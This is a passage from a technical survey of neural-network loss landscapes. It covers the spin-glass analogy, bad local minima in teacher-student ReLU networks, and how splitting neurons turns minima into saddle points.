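This matters because they write that their hypotheses, including the one about bad minima in small networks, "can be directly justified by our theoretical findings". For the architecture they tested, the theory rules out bad minima at every width, so the spread in the MNIST losses must have some other cause. The paper's two histograms also probably show different cases, because the spin-glass energies cluster near −1.6, which fits H = 3, a network with two hidden layers, while the MNIST network has one.

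The prediction is also false for real networks. A network with one hidden layer has a bad local minimum on Świrszcz and colleagues' five-point dataset, so the simplifications must have removed whatever creates it.

### What the assumptions remove

Choromanska and two of her co-authors, LeCun and Ben Arous, asked in *Open Problem* (2015), a note for a conference on learning theory, whether some of the assumptions could be dropped without losing the connection to spin glasses.

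*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) gave a partial answer and also made the most serious objection, that the labels have disappeared from the formula. The loss is the same whatever the labels are, so there is nothing to learn. The formula describes the loss on one example, and averaging it over P independent examples gives the same kind of random function with coefficients smaller by a factor of √P. More data flattens the landscape without changing its general form, because the examples have nothing in common.

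Kawaguchi counts seven original assumptions, splitting some of those listed above. He dropped five and kept weaker versions of the two about path activity, that all paths are active with the same probability and that their activity is independent of the inputs and weights. His loss compares the average output with the labels, so it again uses real data and labels. Under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of this loss is global, at any depth and width.

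This is a stronger conclusion from fewer assumptions, but it removes the difference between small and large networks, because the average output of such a network is the output of a linear network, one without any activation function. For example, the toy neuron max(0, wx) from the first section got stuck at every negative w on the examples x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 2. If the neuron were on with probability ρ whatever its weight, its average output would be ρwx. The loss would be 2.5·(ρw − 1)², a single bowl, and gradient descent would reach the bottom from any start.

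The assumption about path activity removes the mechanism that trapped the small networks in the earlier examples. A real ReLU neuron gets stuck because its weights decide which examples it responds to. That dependence on the weights lets networks learn functions such as |x|, which no linear network can represent. A model that restores the data but keeps this assumption can't explain why width matters.

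### Do networks train like glasses?

Even if the derivation fails, real networks might still behave like spin glasses. Sagun and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, thought the two systems were "not mathematically analogous" because the weights in a network connect differently from the spins in a glass. They suggested that both were examples of a more general phenomenon, and looked for a floor in networks as well.

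Sagun and colleagues trained a teacher with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units on half of MNIST, then trained students to copy its output probabilities on the other half. The final training loss fell from 0.0183 for students with two layers of 50 units to 0.0168 for students with two layers of 1,200. The researchers expected students at least as large as the teacher to be able to reach zero, so they interpreted the remaining loss as a floor like that of a spin glass. However, they report using cross-entropy, which cannot fall below the average entropy of the teacher's output probabilities. This entropy is above zero, so unless they subtracted it, the larger students may have been close to the global minimum.

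In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) compared how neural networks train with how the H = 3 spin glass evolves. They trained four networks, from one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units to an 18-layer image network, and recorded how far the weights moved over time. The networks and the glass both showed ageing, meaning that the longer the system had been running, the longer it took to move a given distance. In both, the slowdown seemed to come from a growing number of flat directions, not from climbing over barriers.

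In the final stage, the spin glass stays near its threshold, above the global minimum, and continues to age, whereas the networks reached a training loss close to zero, stopped ageing and then drifted near the bottom of the landscape. This contradicts the 2015 paper's theory, in which reaching the global minimum becomes harder as the network grows. It also undermines that paper's advice not to look for the global minimum, to the extent that the advice rests on the difficulty of finding it.

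Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut the hidden layer of the first network to 10 units and trained it on CIFAR-10. Its loss levelled off above zero, and for a while its weights stopped moving away from where they were, like trapped spins in a glass. They conjectured that there are two phases, an easy one for networks that are large relative to their data and a hard, glassy one for networks that are too small.

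The 10-unit network studied by Baity-Jesi and colleagues is the best evidence in this literature that small networks behave like glasses, but it doesn't establish that the network was in a bad minimum. Ten neurons are very few for CIFAR-10, and even the best weights may leave a substantial loss. Weights that had settled near a global minimum would also stop moving away from their earlier positions. Baity-Jesi and colleagues left open whether a good solution existed that would take a very long time to find.

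In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) made a much larger comparison, with about ten thousand networks, most of which learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits. The networks had six hidden layers of 30 to 82 units. The researchers compared them with structural glasses, which are disordered solids such as window glass. Training loss dropped from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ once there were roughly 0.18 weights per training image, or a width of about 45. Above that width, whether a run reached zero loss still depended strongly on its starting weights.

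At low temperatures, meaning little training noise, these networks aged. But Kerr Winter and Janssen found no caging, the temporary trapping of particles by their neighbours that is typical of glasses, even in networks too small to fit the data. They also saw no sign that the time the weights take to move away from their current values becomes infinite at any temperature above zero, as it would in a glass. These results don't fit easily with the trapped 10-unit network, although the two studies used different depths, data and training noise. If small networks have a glassy phase, being unable to fit the data is apparently not enough to put a network in it.

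### What survives

The theorems about spin glasses hold, and the saddle-point argument is still a reasonable explanation of why gradient descent on a network with many weights rarely stops at a very high loss. The argument is only an intuition, though, because the evidence that real networks resemble random functions is weak. The dynamics of both networks and glasses also slow down along flat directions.

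The spin-glass argument does not explain why larger networks reach a lower loss. In the spin glass, a larger Λ narrows the range of results around a floor, but that floor is always the same fraction of the way down to the global minimum. A spin glass has no data to fit, so nothing in it corresponds to the approximation error, which tends to fall as a network gets wider.

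## Does a network with just enough neurons get stuck?

In the teacher-student setting, unlike in a spin glass, the size of the task is known. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, any local minimum with positive loss is bad.

Safran and Shamir's 2018 setting has become the standard test case. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, and each network outputs the sum of its neurons' outputs. The teacher has k neurons, whose input weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. In the simplest version, each teacher neuron reads a single input, so the teacher computes max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_k). The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the population squared loss.

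The dead neurons that trapped the small networks in the first section can't occur in this setting, because any neuron with nonzero weights and no bias is active for half of all inputs.

### The loss in closed form

With normal inputs, the average over all possible inputs has an exact formula. For two neurons with input weights w and v at an angle θ, the average product of their outputs is

f(w, v) = |w|·|v|·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) / 2π.

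For weights of length one, this is 0.5 if the neurons point the same way, 0.159 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Expanding the square in the loss gives

loss = ½ Σ f(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ f(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σ f(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where the w's belong to the student, the v's belong to the teacher, and each sum covers all pairs.

When the student and teacher each have one neuron of length one, the loss is 0.5 − f(w, v). It is 0.5 when the two neurons point in opposite directions, 0.341 when they are at a right angle and 0 when they point the same way. The loss falls steadily as the angle between them shrinks, so a student neuron that starts out pointing the wrong way can follow the slope to the teacher's direction, and it can get stuck only when there are other neurons.

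### From a suspicious end point to a proof

Safran and Shamir had exact formulas for the gradient and the Hessian but could not solve for the critical points, so they ran gradient descent and proved that some of the points where it stopped are close to bad minima.

Suppose that at such a point the gradient has length at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ, and the third derivatives are at most B. A move of length t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

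−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is tiny and λ is clearly positive, this expression is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the lowest point in the ball lies inside the sphere and is a local minimum. The loss cannot drop to zero over such a short distance, so the minimum is bad. At width 6, λ is at least 0.0047, r is about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is at least 0.025.

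They proved in this way that bad minima exist when the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, for every number from 6 to 20. When the student has one extra neuron, they proved it for teachers with 8 neurons and with 10 to 19. The result also holds when there are more inputs than neurons. With enough inputs, it holds for nearly all teachers with random weights, because random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach zero loss.

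### How often does training end there?

To measure how often training reaches these minima, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent on the population loss from 1,000 random starts for each combination of teacher and student size up to 20 neurons. No run stopped at a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so successful and stuck runs were easy to tell apart. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 10,000 starts per size. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad minimum.

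| Teacher neurons | Matched width, Safran and Shamir | Matched width, Huang and colleagues | One extra neuron, Safran and Shamir | One extra neuron, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% | none found | not reported |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
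| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| 20 | 94% | 94.8% | not tested | not reported |

Among networks with just enough neurons, larger ones get stuck more often. This is the opposite of the popular claim that small networks get stuck more, if "small" refers to the number of neurons. Safran and Shamir found no stuck runs when the network had two or more extra neurons.

A network's width relative to its task matters, as the 20-neuron student shows most clearly. It got stuck in 94 percent of runs with a 20-neuron teacher, in 49 percent with a 19-neuron teacher and in none of 1,000 runs with an 18-neuron teacher. Only the task changed between these cases. A 10-neuron student also never got stuck with an 8-neuron teacher. The 2015 MNIST experiment could not separate absolute width from width relative to the task, because it kept the task fixed and every added neuron increased both.

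At matched width, each neuron adds a chance of failure because all of them are needed, unlike in the toy example of the first section, where one lucky neuron was enough and extra neurons made success more likely.

These minima are bad by definition, but the networks in them have learned most of the task. Always guessing the teacher's average output gives a loss of about 1.02 for a six-neuron teacher and 3.41 for a 20-neuron teacher. The stuck runs ended at 0.025 for six neurons and averaged 0.033 for 20, or about 2.5 percent and 1 percent of those losses. So most large matched networks end in a bad minimum, but its loss is much lower than "poor valley" usually implies.

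### One neuron pointing the wrong way

Three of the 1,000 runs at width 6 got stuck, and all three found the same solution, apart from the order of the neurons. These are its weights, rounded:

| | Input 1 | Its own input | Each other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.60 | (same as input 1) | 0.22 |
| Neurons 2 to 6 | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

Neurons 2 to 6 each nearly match one teacher neuron but point about 18 degrees away from it, mostly toward input 1. Neuron 1 should have a weight of 1 on the first input and 0 on the others, but it points about 140 degrees away from that direction.

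A neuron that points exactly backwards is less wrong than it seems, because

max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z.

This neuron's output differs from the right one only by the linear term −z, and the other neurons can supply most of the missing z. A ReLU neuron outputs z/2 + |z|/2, so the linear parts of all the neurons add up to half the sum of their weights times the input. In the stuck network, the weights on input 1 sum to −0.60 + 5 × 0.31, or about 0.94, and those on every other input sum to about 1.01. The teacher's weights sum to exactly 1 on each input, so the linear part is almost right and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the |z| parts.

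Huang and colleagues call this compensation. The neurons that point the right way adjust until they offset the error of the one that points the wrong way, and the gradient vanishes. Turning that neuron back a little would then increase the loss, because the others have already corrected for its error.

Results with other activation functions fit this explanation. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, also differs from its mirror image by a linear term, and Huang and colleagues found wrong-way neurons there too. The S-shaped error function doesn't have this property, and they saw no wrong-way neurons in a few runs with 12 neurons.

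Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, gave both networks a direct linear connection from input to output, which can supply the missing z by itself. With this connection, they proved that if the teacher's neurons all point in directions within one plane and have positive output weights, a student at least as wide as the teacher has no bad minima where the student's output weights are all non-negative.

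### Why the stuck solutions look so regular

The network has 36 weights, but they take only five different values in the table above. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) explains this pattern through symmetry. Reordering the student's neurons doesn't change its function. With this teacher, reordering the inputs doesn't change the loss either, because all inputs have the same distribution and the teacher treats them alike.

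In the perfect solution, each student neuron copies the teacher neuron with the same number. Reordering the neurons and inputs in the same way leaves its weights unchanged, and at width 6 there are 720 such reorderings. Only the 120 that keep neuron 1 and input 1 in place also leave the stuck solution's weights unchanged. Arjevani and Field found that bad minima usually have much of the perfect solution's symmetry. In 100 training runs with 20 neurons, the weights at every end point had a block pattern with this kind of symmetry.

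They could not prove that bad minima must be so symmetric. The pattern disappeared as they shifted the inputs from the range −1 to 1 toward the range 0 to 2, and in networks with more layers it was clear only in the lower layers.

Symmetry makes the minima easier to calculate because so few numbers describe each one. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, derived formulas for several families. For one, two or three wrong-way neurons at matched width k, the loss is roughly

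(number of wrong-way neurons) × 0.297 / k.

The formula is accurate only for large k, and at width 6 it gives about twice the true value. The loss falls as k grows because more neurons compensate for the missing direction. Each one shifts toward it by about 2/k, which adds a squared error of order 1/k², and k such errors add up to order 1/k.

The family with one wrong-way neuron exists at smaller widths too, but only as saddle points. Arjevani and Field treated the width k as a continuous number and calculated that the saddles turn into minima at about k = 5.71. This fits the training runs, which first got stuck at width 6.

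Some families are much worse. In one, all the neurons point roughly backwards, and the loss approaches 0.18 as the network grows instead of falling to zero. This family and the perfect solution each have k! copies, one for each ordering of the neurons. But from the usual random starts, training seems to end in the milder families.

### Why larger matched networks fail more

Huang and colleagues found the same families with a different method. They track two sets of overlaps, Q and R. Q holds the dot products wᵢ·wⱼ between the weights of each pair of student neurons, and R holds the dot products between the weights of each student neuron and each teacher neuron, both divided by the number of inputs. The overlaps determine all lengths and angles, and therefore the loss. With 17 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons, there are 442 different overlaps, however many inputs the networks have.

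Gradient descent with very small steps gives exact equations for how Q and R change, so Huang and colleagues could follow training without simulating the weights. To find where training stops, they assumed that the student's neurons split into a wrong-way group and a right-way group, and that neurons within each group are interchangeable. They solved numerically for the 11 unknowns that remained. The predictions matched the separate loss levels at which their simulated runs stopped.

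For a teacher with 17 neurons, they report how many of 10,000 runs ended with each number of wrong-way neurons. The last row of the table counts the remaining runs.

| Wrong-way neurons | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
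| 5 or more, or not settled | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

If each of the 17 neurons independently ended up the wrong way with a probability of 11.3 percent, the shares for zero to four wrong-way neurons would be 13, 28, 29, 18 and 8 percent. These are almost exactly the shares that Huang and colleagues found, shown in the first column. Neurons in a network influence each other, so this calculation only describes the outcome, but it shows why a network that needs all of its neurons rarely succeeds when it has many.

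The risk per neuron also grows with width. The same calculation on Safran and Shamir's matched runs gives 0.05 percent at width 6, 4 percent at width 10 and 13 percent at width 20. This may be because compensation gets easier when more neurons share it.

Arjevani and Field suggested counting the copies of each minimum as a rough guide to how often training reaches it. At width k, for every copy of the perfect solution there are k copies with one wrong-way neuron and k(k − 1)/2 copies with two. This gives 6 and 15 copies at width 6, and 20 and 190 at width 20. The 17-neuron runs fit this idea if each further wrong-way neuron makes training about eight times less likely to reach any single copy. Copies with one or two wrong-way neurons are so much more numerous that more runs still end at them than at the perfect solution.

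This also explains why, in the 2018 results, the average loss of stuck runs at matched width fell from 0.025 at width 6 to 0.020 at width 9, then rose to 0.033 at width 20. Each wrong-way neuron adds less to the loss in a wider network, but wider networks end up with more of them.

### What one or two extra neurons change

Adding one student neuron removes the mild failures first. With 18 students, no run ended with one wrong-way neuron, and the share with two fell from 29 to 2 percent, but the share with four did not fall. An extra neuron can create a downhill path out of some stuck solutions, but others remain minima. Huang and colleagues found that these minima are new arrangements that involve the extra neuron.

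Runs that get stuck despite an extra neuron therefore have a higher average loss than runs that get stuck at matched width. Safran and Shamir also found this with a 17-neuron teacher, where the average loss of stuck runs was 0.027 at matched width and 0.031 with one extra neuron.

The results for one extra neuron are less certain than those for matched width. Huang and colleagues say their repeat of the 2018 experiment closely agrees with the original, which is true at matched width but not with one extra neuron. In that case, with a 10-neuron teacher, 1.9 percent of their runs got stuck, compared with 0.1 percent for Safran and Shamir. With a 17-neuron teacher, the figures were 36.9 and 20.9 percent. These differences are far too large to be chance. The two groups may have used different starting weights, which would matter if the basins of the remaining minima are small.

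Huang and colleagues also contradict themselves in places. They write that one extra neuron leaves "nearly all trajectories converging to zero loss", but in their tables 59.29, 64.18 and 57.50 percent of runs do so with 18 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons, trained by plain gradient descent. With 19 student neurons, the figure is 99.63 percent in one table and 77.50 percent in another. Chance would move these figures by about one percentage point at most over 10,000 runs, so the training settings or the criteria for success must have differed. The 77.50 percent may include runs that were still descending when the simulation ended.

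For 19 students, the higher figure is more believable, since none of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs with two extra neurons got stuck. Bad minima probably still exist at that width. At the 0.36 percent rate in the table above, about four runs in a thousand would get stuck, so finding none would be somewhat unlikely.

Results also differ on which minima survive when the student network has extra neurons. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that the family of minima with one unlearned teacher neuron remains after adding one student neuron, provided the teacher has at least eight neurons. It disappears with two extra neurons. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution with one wrong-way neuron after adding a single neuron.

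The two groups may be counting different things. Safran and Shamir printed the weights of the only stuck run they found with 8 teacher and 9 student neurons. Seven student neurons have each nearly copied a teacher neuron. The other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, with weights of −0.19 and −0.49 on its input. The run therefore has a count of one if you count unlearned teacher neurons and two if you count wrong-way student neurons. The weights also take seven different values, as many as Arjevani and Field's formula allows for that family, and the number of teacher neurons, eight, matches their threshold.

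### Other teachers

The threshold of six neurons applies to teachers whose neurons point at right angles to each other. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with three neurons and two inputs for which bad minima exist at every student width of three or more, so for some tasks extra width never removes them all.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, tested how much the teacher's directions affect the odds of success. They trained students as wide as their teachers, this time with biases and adjustable output weights, on three kinds of teacher. In the first, the neurons pointed in directions as different as possible, and half had negative output weights. In the second, the directions were random. In the third, all the neurons pointed into the same narrow cone and had positive output weights.

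In almost all settings, students succeeded most often with the first kind of teacher and least often with the third. They also succeeded less often as the teacher grew from 2 to 16 neurons, as in the 2018 experiment, and more often as the number of inputs grew from 2 to 16.

Some failures have other causes. If a teacher has two neurons whose output weights have opposite signs, both student neurons can converge to the same teacher neuron and leave the other unlearned. With a finite dataset, a neuron's bias can also move its activation boundary outside the data, so that the neuron is either inactive or active on every example.

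The teacher's neuron count is therefore an imperfect measure of how hard a task is. Sandbrink and colleagues point to earlier experiments with "hard teachers", which students with twice as many neurons rarely learned to copy. Two extra neurons were enough in the 2018 experiment partly because its teachers were comparatively easy.

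## Why does adding a neuron turn some bad minima into saddle points?

With the 17-neuron teacher, adding one neuron to the student eliminated the stuck state with a single wrong-way neuron. The student can copy the teacher without the extra neuron, but the neuron adds directions to the loss landscape, and some of them can lead down from a point that used to be a minimum.

The calculation that finds these directions goes back to Fukumizu and Amari's *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999). They proved that every critical point of a network with n − 1 hidden neurons produces lines of critical points in a network with n.

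### Splitting a neuron in two

Take a network with one output at a critical point and pick a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, where a is not zero. In a network with one more neuron, replace it with two copies that have the same input weights w and the output weights μa and (1 − μ)a, where μ can be any number. If σ is the activation function, the copies together output

μa·σ(w·x) + (1 − μ)a·σ(w·x) = a·σ(w·x),

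so the network's function and its loss stay the same. With μ = 0.5 the copies share the work equally, and with μ = 3 their output weights are 3a and −2a. With μ = 0 one copy is silent.

The gradient also stays zero. Let r(x) be the network's error on input x, its output minus the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the average of r·σ(w·x) for a neuron's output weight, and the output weight times the average of r·σ′(w·x)·x for its input weights. Both averages are zero for the original neuron, and the copies have the same w and r, so the averages are zero for them too. Every value of μ therefore gives a critical point, and these points form a straight line of constant loss.

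### Moving the copies apart

The wider network can move the two copies separately. Shift the input weights of the first copy by (1 − μ)u and those of the second by −μu, where u is a small vector. The average of the two positions, weighted by μ and 1 − μ, is still w. To second order in u, the outputs of the copies change by

μa·[(1 − μ)·σ′·(u·x) + ½(1 − μ)²·σ″·(u·x)²] and

(1 − μ)a·[−μ·σ′·(u·x) + ½μ²·σ″·(u·x)²],

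with both derivatives of σ taken at w·x. The terms with σ′ cancel, and the rest add up to ½aμ(1 − μ)·σ″·(u·x)². If the output changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by the average of rδ + ½δ². Here δ is already of second order in u, so ½δ² is negligible, and

change in loss ≈ ½·aμ(1 − μ)·uᵀSu, where S is the average of r(x)·σ″(w·x)·xxᵀ.

The matrix xxᵀ holds the products of all pairs of inputs, so uᵀSu is just the average of r·σ″·(u·x)².

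This also shows how the original point could have been a minimum even if aS has negative eigenvalues. In the narrow network, moving the single neuron by u changes the output to first order, which adds ½a² times the average of (σ′·(u·x))² to the loss. This increase can outweigh the decrease from a negative eigenvalue of aS. Two copies of the neuron can move in opposite directions so that their first-order changes cancel, which removes the added term.

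For a small example, let the activation be z², let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal numbers, and let the target be x₁² + x₂². One neuron can respond to only one direction, and its best output is (4/3)x₁², or the same function rotated, with a loss of 4/3. At this point a = 4/3 and w = (1, 0), and the only nonzero entry of S is −16/3, for the second input. Split the neuron with μ = 0.5 and move the copies apart by u = (0, t). They now compute

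⅔(x₁ + ½t·x₂)² + ⅔(x₁ − ½t·x₂)² = (4/3)x₁² + (t²/3)x₂²,

and the loss falls by about (8/9)t², as the formula predicts. The pair has begun to supply the missing x₂² term. From there the loss can fall steadily to zero, which the network reaches with output weights of ½ and input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1).

### Which points on the line are minima?

If the narrow network was at a local minimum with a positive loss, the signs of aS and μ(1 − μ) determine whether each point on the line is a local minimum or a saddle point.

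| Eigenvalues of aS | μ between 0 and 1 | μ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minima | Saddle points |
| All negative | Saddle points | Local minima |
| Some positive, some negative | Saddle points | Saddle points |

At μ = 0 and μ = 1 the second-order term vanishes, but the point is still a saddle whenever S is not zero. At these values of μ, one copy has an output weight of zero, so its input weights can shift by u without changing the network's output. After the shift, the derivative of the loss with respect to that output weight is about ½uᵀSu. When this is not zero, a small output weight of the opposite sign lowers the loss.

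Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove this classification for smooth activations and any number of copies. The second-order formula covers only moves that separate the copies, so they use another argument to show that the minima in the table really are minima. For positive aS, they take any nearby setting of the wide network and merge the copies into one neuron, adding their output weights and averaging their input weights. The merged network is close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least as high, and separating the copies again cannot lower it.

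When a neuron is split into three or more copies, the result can be a minimum only if the copies' shares of the output weight are all positive, or all negative except one. The shares 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4 fit neither pattern, so they give a saddle whenever S is not zero. Ding and colleagues also prove that splitting a neuron at a saddle point produces only saddle points. But if a neuron's output on the data doesn't respond to small changes in its weights, splitting it at a local minimum leaves every point on the line a minimum.

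Martinelli and colleagues measured how often training ends on a stretch of minima like those in the table. They fitted networks of one to five neurons to a function of two inputs. Without biases, 10 to 30 percent of runs ended with at least two neurons that had identical input weights, and with exactly the same loss as a smaller network. When they added biases, which gives S an extra row and column, almost no runs ended this way.

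Networks with several outputs have even fewer of these stretches because the copies can also shift their output weights in opposite directions, toward different outputs. This adds a second-order term that pairs changes in input weights with changes in output weights. Unless the matrix in that term is zero, some combination of these changes lowers the loss. Martinelli and colleagues cite an argument by Petzka and Sminchisescu that this matrix is extremely unlikely to be zero in practice.

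### What changes for ReLU

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at that kink. In a finite dataset, usually no example lies exactly on a neuron's boundary w·x = 0. In that case S is zero, and splitting the neuron creates no direction that lowers the loss. After any small change to the weights, both copies are still on for the same examples, where their sum is a linear function of the input. The original neuron could have produced the same function by adjusting its own weights. In a network with one output, every split version of a local minimum is therefore still a local minimum.

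*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that a ReLU network's minimum remains a minimum after adding dead neurons, which are off on all the data. It also shows that, under further conditions, replicating a live neuron turns the minimum into a saddle point.

*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2024) also covers the case where examples lie on a boundary. Wu, Şimşek and Ged define "escape neurons" using only first-order conditions, and prove that a critical point without any escape neuron is a local minimum. If the network has a single output, a critical point with an escape neuron is never a local minimum. They use this to describe how a network that starts from very small weights moves from one saddle to the next.

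The population loss behaves more like the smooth case, because some inputs always lie near the boundary. S then depends on the average error at the boundary and is usually not zero. As a dataset grows, its examples lie closer to each boundary, which shrinks the region where small moves of the copies change nothing. So for large datasets, the population loss is probably the better guide to what training encounters.

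### Old minima that become saddles

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, applied splitting to the orthogonal-teacher setting of the previous section, with k teacher neurons. They proved that the population loss is twice continuously differentiable wherever no neuron's input weights are all zero, so S is well defined. Their formula for the Hessian gives S exactly. For student neuron i, the eigenvalues of S add up to a positive multiple of

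Σ |wⱼ|·sin θ(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ sin θ(wᵢ, vⱼ),

where θ is the angle between two neurons, the first sum covers the other student neurons and the second covers the teacher's. Long student neurons make this number larger, and the teacher's neurons make it smaller.

Safran and colleagues proved that if the lengths of the student's neurons add up to at most k at a bad minimum, then S has a negative eigenvalue for at least one neuron. Splitting that neuron with any μ between 0 and 1 turns the minimum into a saddle. They couldn't prove that all bad minima meet the length condition, so they checked it numerically. For every width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary random starts and 100 starts with very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and S had a negative eigenvalue for every neuron, so splitting any neuron would turn the minimum into a saddle.

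The stuck six-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works. The rounded weights given there imply lengths of about 0.78 for one neuron and 1.04 for each of the other five, for a total of about 5.99, just under 6. For the wrong-way neuron, S has one eigenvalue of about −0.09, four of about −0.05, and one of 0 along the neuron's own direction. The steepest downhill direction turns one copy toward the teacher neuron that the student has not learned and the other away from it.

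Arjevani and Field objected in 2022 that this way of adding a neuron is contrived. It shows that copies of old minima are saddles but leaves open whether the wider network has minima of its own. They therefore followed whole families of critical points as the student network grew. In the family where all neurons point roughly backwards, one extra neuron does turn the minima into saddles. For large networks, the eigenvalue that makes them saddles is only about −0.0075, while the smallest eigenvalue before the addition was 0.09.

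For teachers of at least eight neurons, the minima with one unlearned teacher neuron remain minima after adding one extra neuron, but become saddle points after adding two. The first extra neuron lowers the curvature in the relevant directions from 0.091 to 0.023, which is still positive. The second introduces a negative eigenvalue of −0.12 or lower. The first lowers the loss at these points by only about 10 percent, and the second by almost nothing, so the extra neurons help by creating a direction in which the loss can decrease rather than by improving the fit at the stuck point.

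The small remaining curvature may also explain why training rarely finds these minima when the teacher has only slightly more than eight neurons. According to Arjevani and Field, many saddle points move closer to the minimum and its basin shrinks quickly as the curvature approaches zero.

### How many critical points does a wide network inherit?

A wide network contains many versions of each critical point of a narrower one, because it can copy any of the neurons and arrange them in any order. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), Şimşek, Ged and colleagues counted these versions for smooth activations. They assumed that the smallest network that reaches zero loss has r\* neurons and that its solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons.

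Their first formula, G(r, m), gives the number of ways m neurons can copy r different neurons, copying each at least once. For r = 2 and m = 3, each of the three neurons copies one of two originals, which gives 2³ = 8 assignments. Removing the two in which all three copy the same original leaves G(2, 3) = 6. Each assignment corresponds to a flat sheet of critical points, since copies of the same neuron can split its output weight in any proportion.

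Global minima have extra versions because, when the error is zero, a neuron that contributes nothing to the output can have any input weights without creating a slope. If two neurons are enough for the task and the network has three, the unused neuron can be in any of three places and the other two can be in either order. This adds 6 sheets, for a total of T(2, 3) = 12 sheets of global minima. Each critical point of the one-neuron network produces only G(1, 3) = 1 sheet.

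For larger tasks, the inherited critical points outnumber the global minima at first. Suppose the task needs ten neurons. The formulas give these numbers of sheets for each distinct critical point of the nine-neuron network:

| Extra neurons | Sheets from one nine-neuron critical point | Sheets of global minima | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 million | 3.6 million | 4.5 |
| 1 | 419 million | 240 million | 1.75 |
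| 2 | 8.1 billion | 9.1 billion | 0.89 |
| 3 | 130 billion | 259 billion | 0.50 |

If the nine-neuron network has five distinct critical points, the ratios are five times as high, and narrower networks add further sheets. For large tasks with h extra neurons, the ratio in the last column is roughly r\*/(2(h + 1)), so larger tasks need more extra neurons to bring it below one.

With enough width, subspaces of global minima always outnumber subspaces of saddle points. Şimşek and colleagues showed that the ratio of saddle to global-minimum subspaces, summed over all narrower widths, is at most ((r\* − 1)/r\*)ᵐ, provided that the narrower networks don't have too many distinct critical points. For r\* = 10 and m = 50, that is about half a percent. In networks with several hidden layers of equal width the ratios multiply, so with two layers a ratio of 1.75 becomes 3.1 and a ratio of 0.50 becomes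 0.25.

These counts are only a rough guide to training because they measure the number of sheets, not the size of their basins. Most of the inherited sheets probably consist of saddle points, which slow training without trapping it. Şimşek and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with very small steps never makes two different neurons identical in finite time, so a run can approach these sheets but not reach them.

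The counts also leave out the matched network's own critical points, including the bad minima described in the previous section. For a ten-neuron task with one extra neuron, each distinct bad minimum of the matched network contributes 0.83 times as many sheets as the global minima. With three extra neurons the figure is still 0.55, so the sheets of global minima come to outnumber the others more slowly than the table suggests.

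### Stuck states that splitting cannot explain

Suppose a student with one extra neuron gets stuck at a bad local minimum in the orthogonal-teacher setting. If two of its neurons pointed in the same direction, merging them would give a critical point of the matched network. That critical point can't be a saddle, because the wider network can reproduce every small move of the narrower one and so would also have a downhill direction. It also can't be one of the minima that Safran and colleagues found, because splitting any neuron in those gives a saddle. The stuck network must therefore be a new arrangement in which all the neurons point in different directions.

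This fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that the stuck states at this width are new arrangements. They also tested the old states directly by making small random changes to the weights of stuck networks of matched width, then running 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The networks stayed within 0.001 of where they had started. With a silent neuron added, they moved away from the old state even when the random changes were tiny. The runs that still get stuck with one extra neuron must therefore be ending somewhere else. For ReLU networks, this also answers a question Şimşek and colleagues left open, whether wide networks have critical points that they don't inherit from narrower ones.

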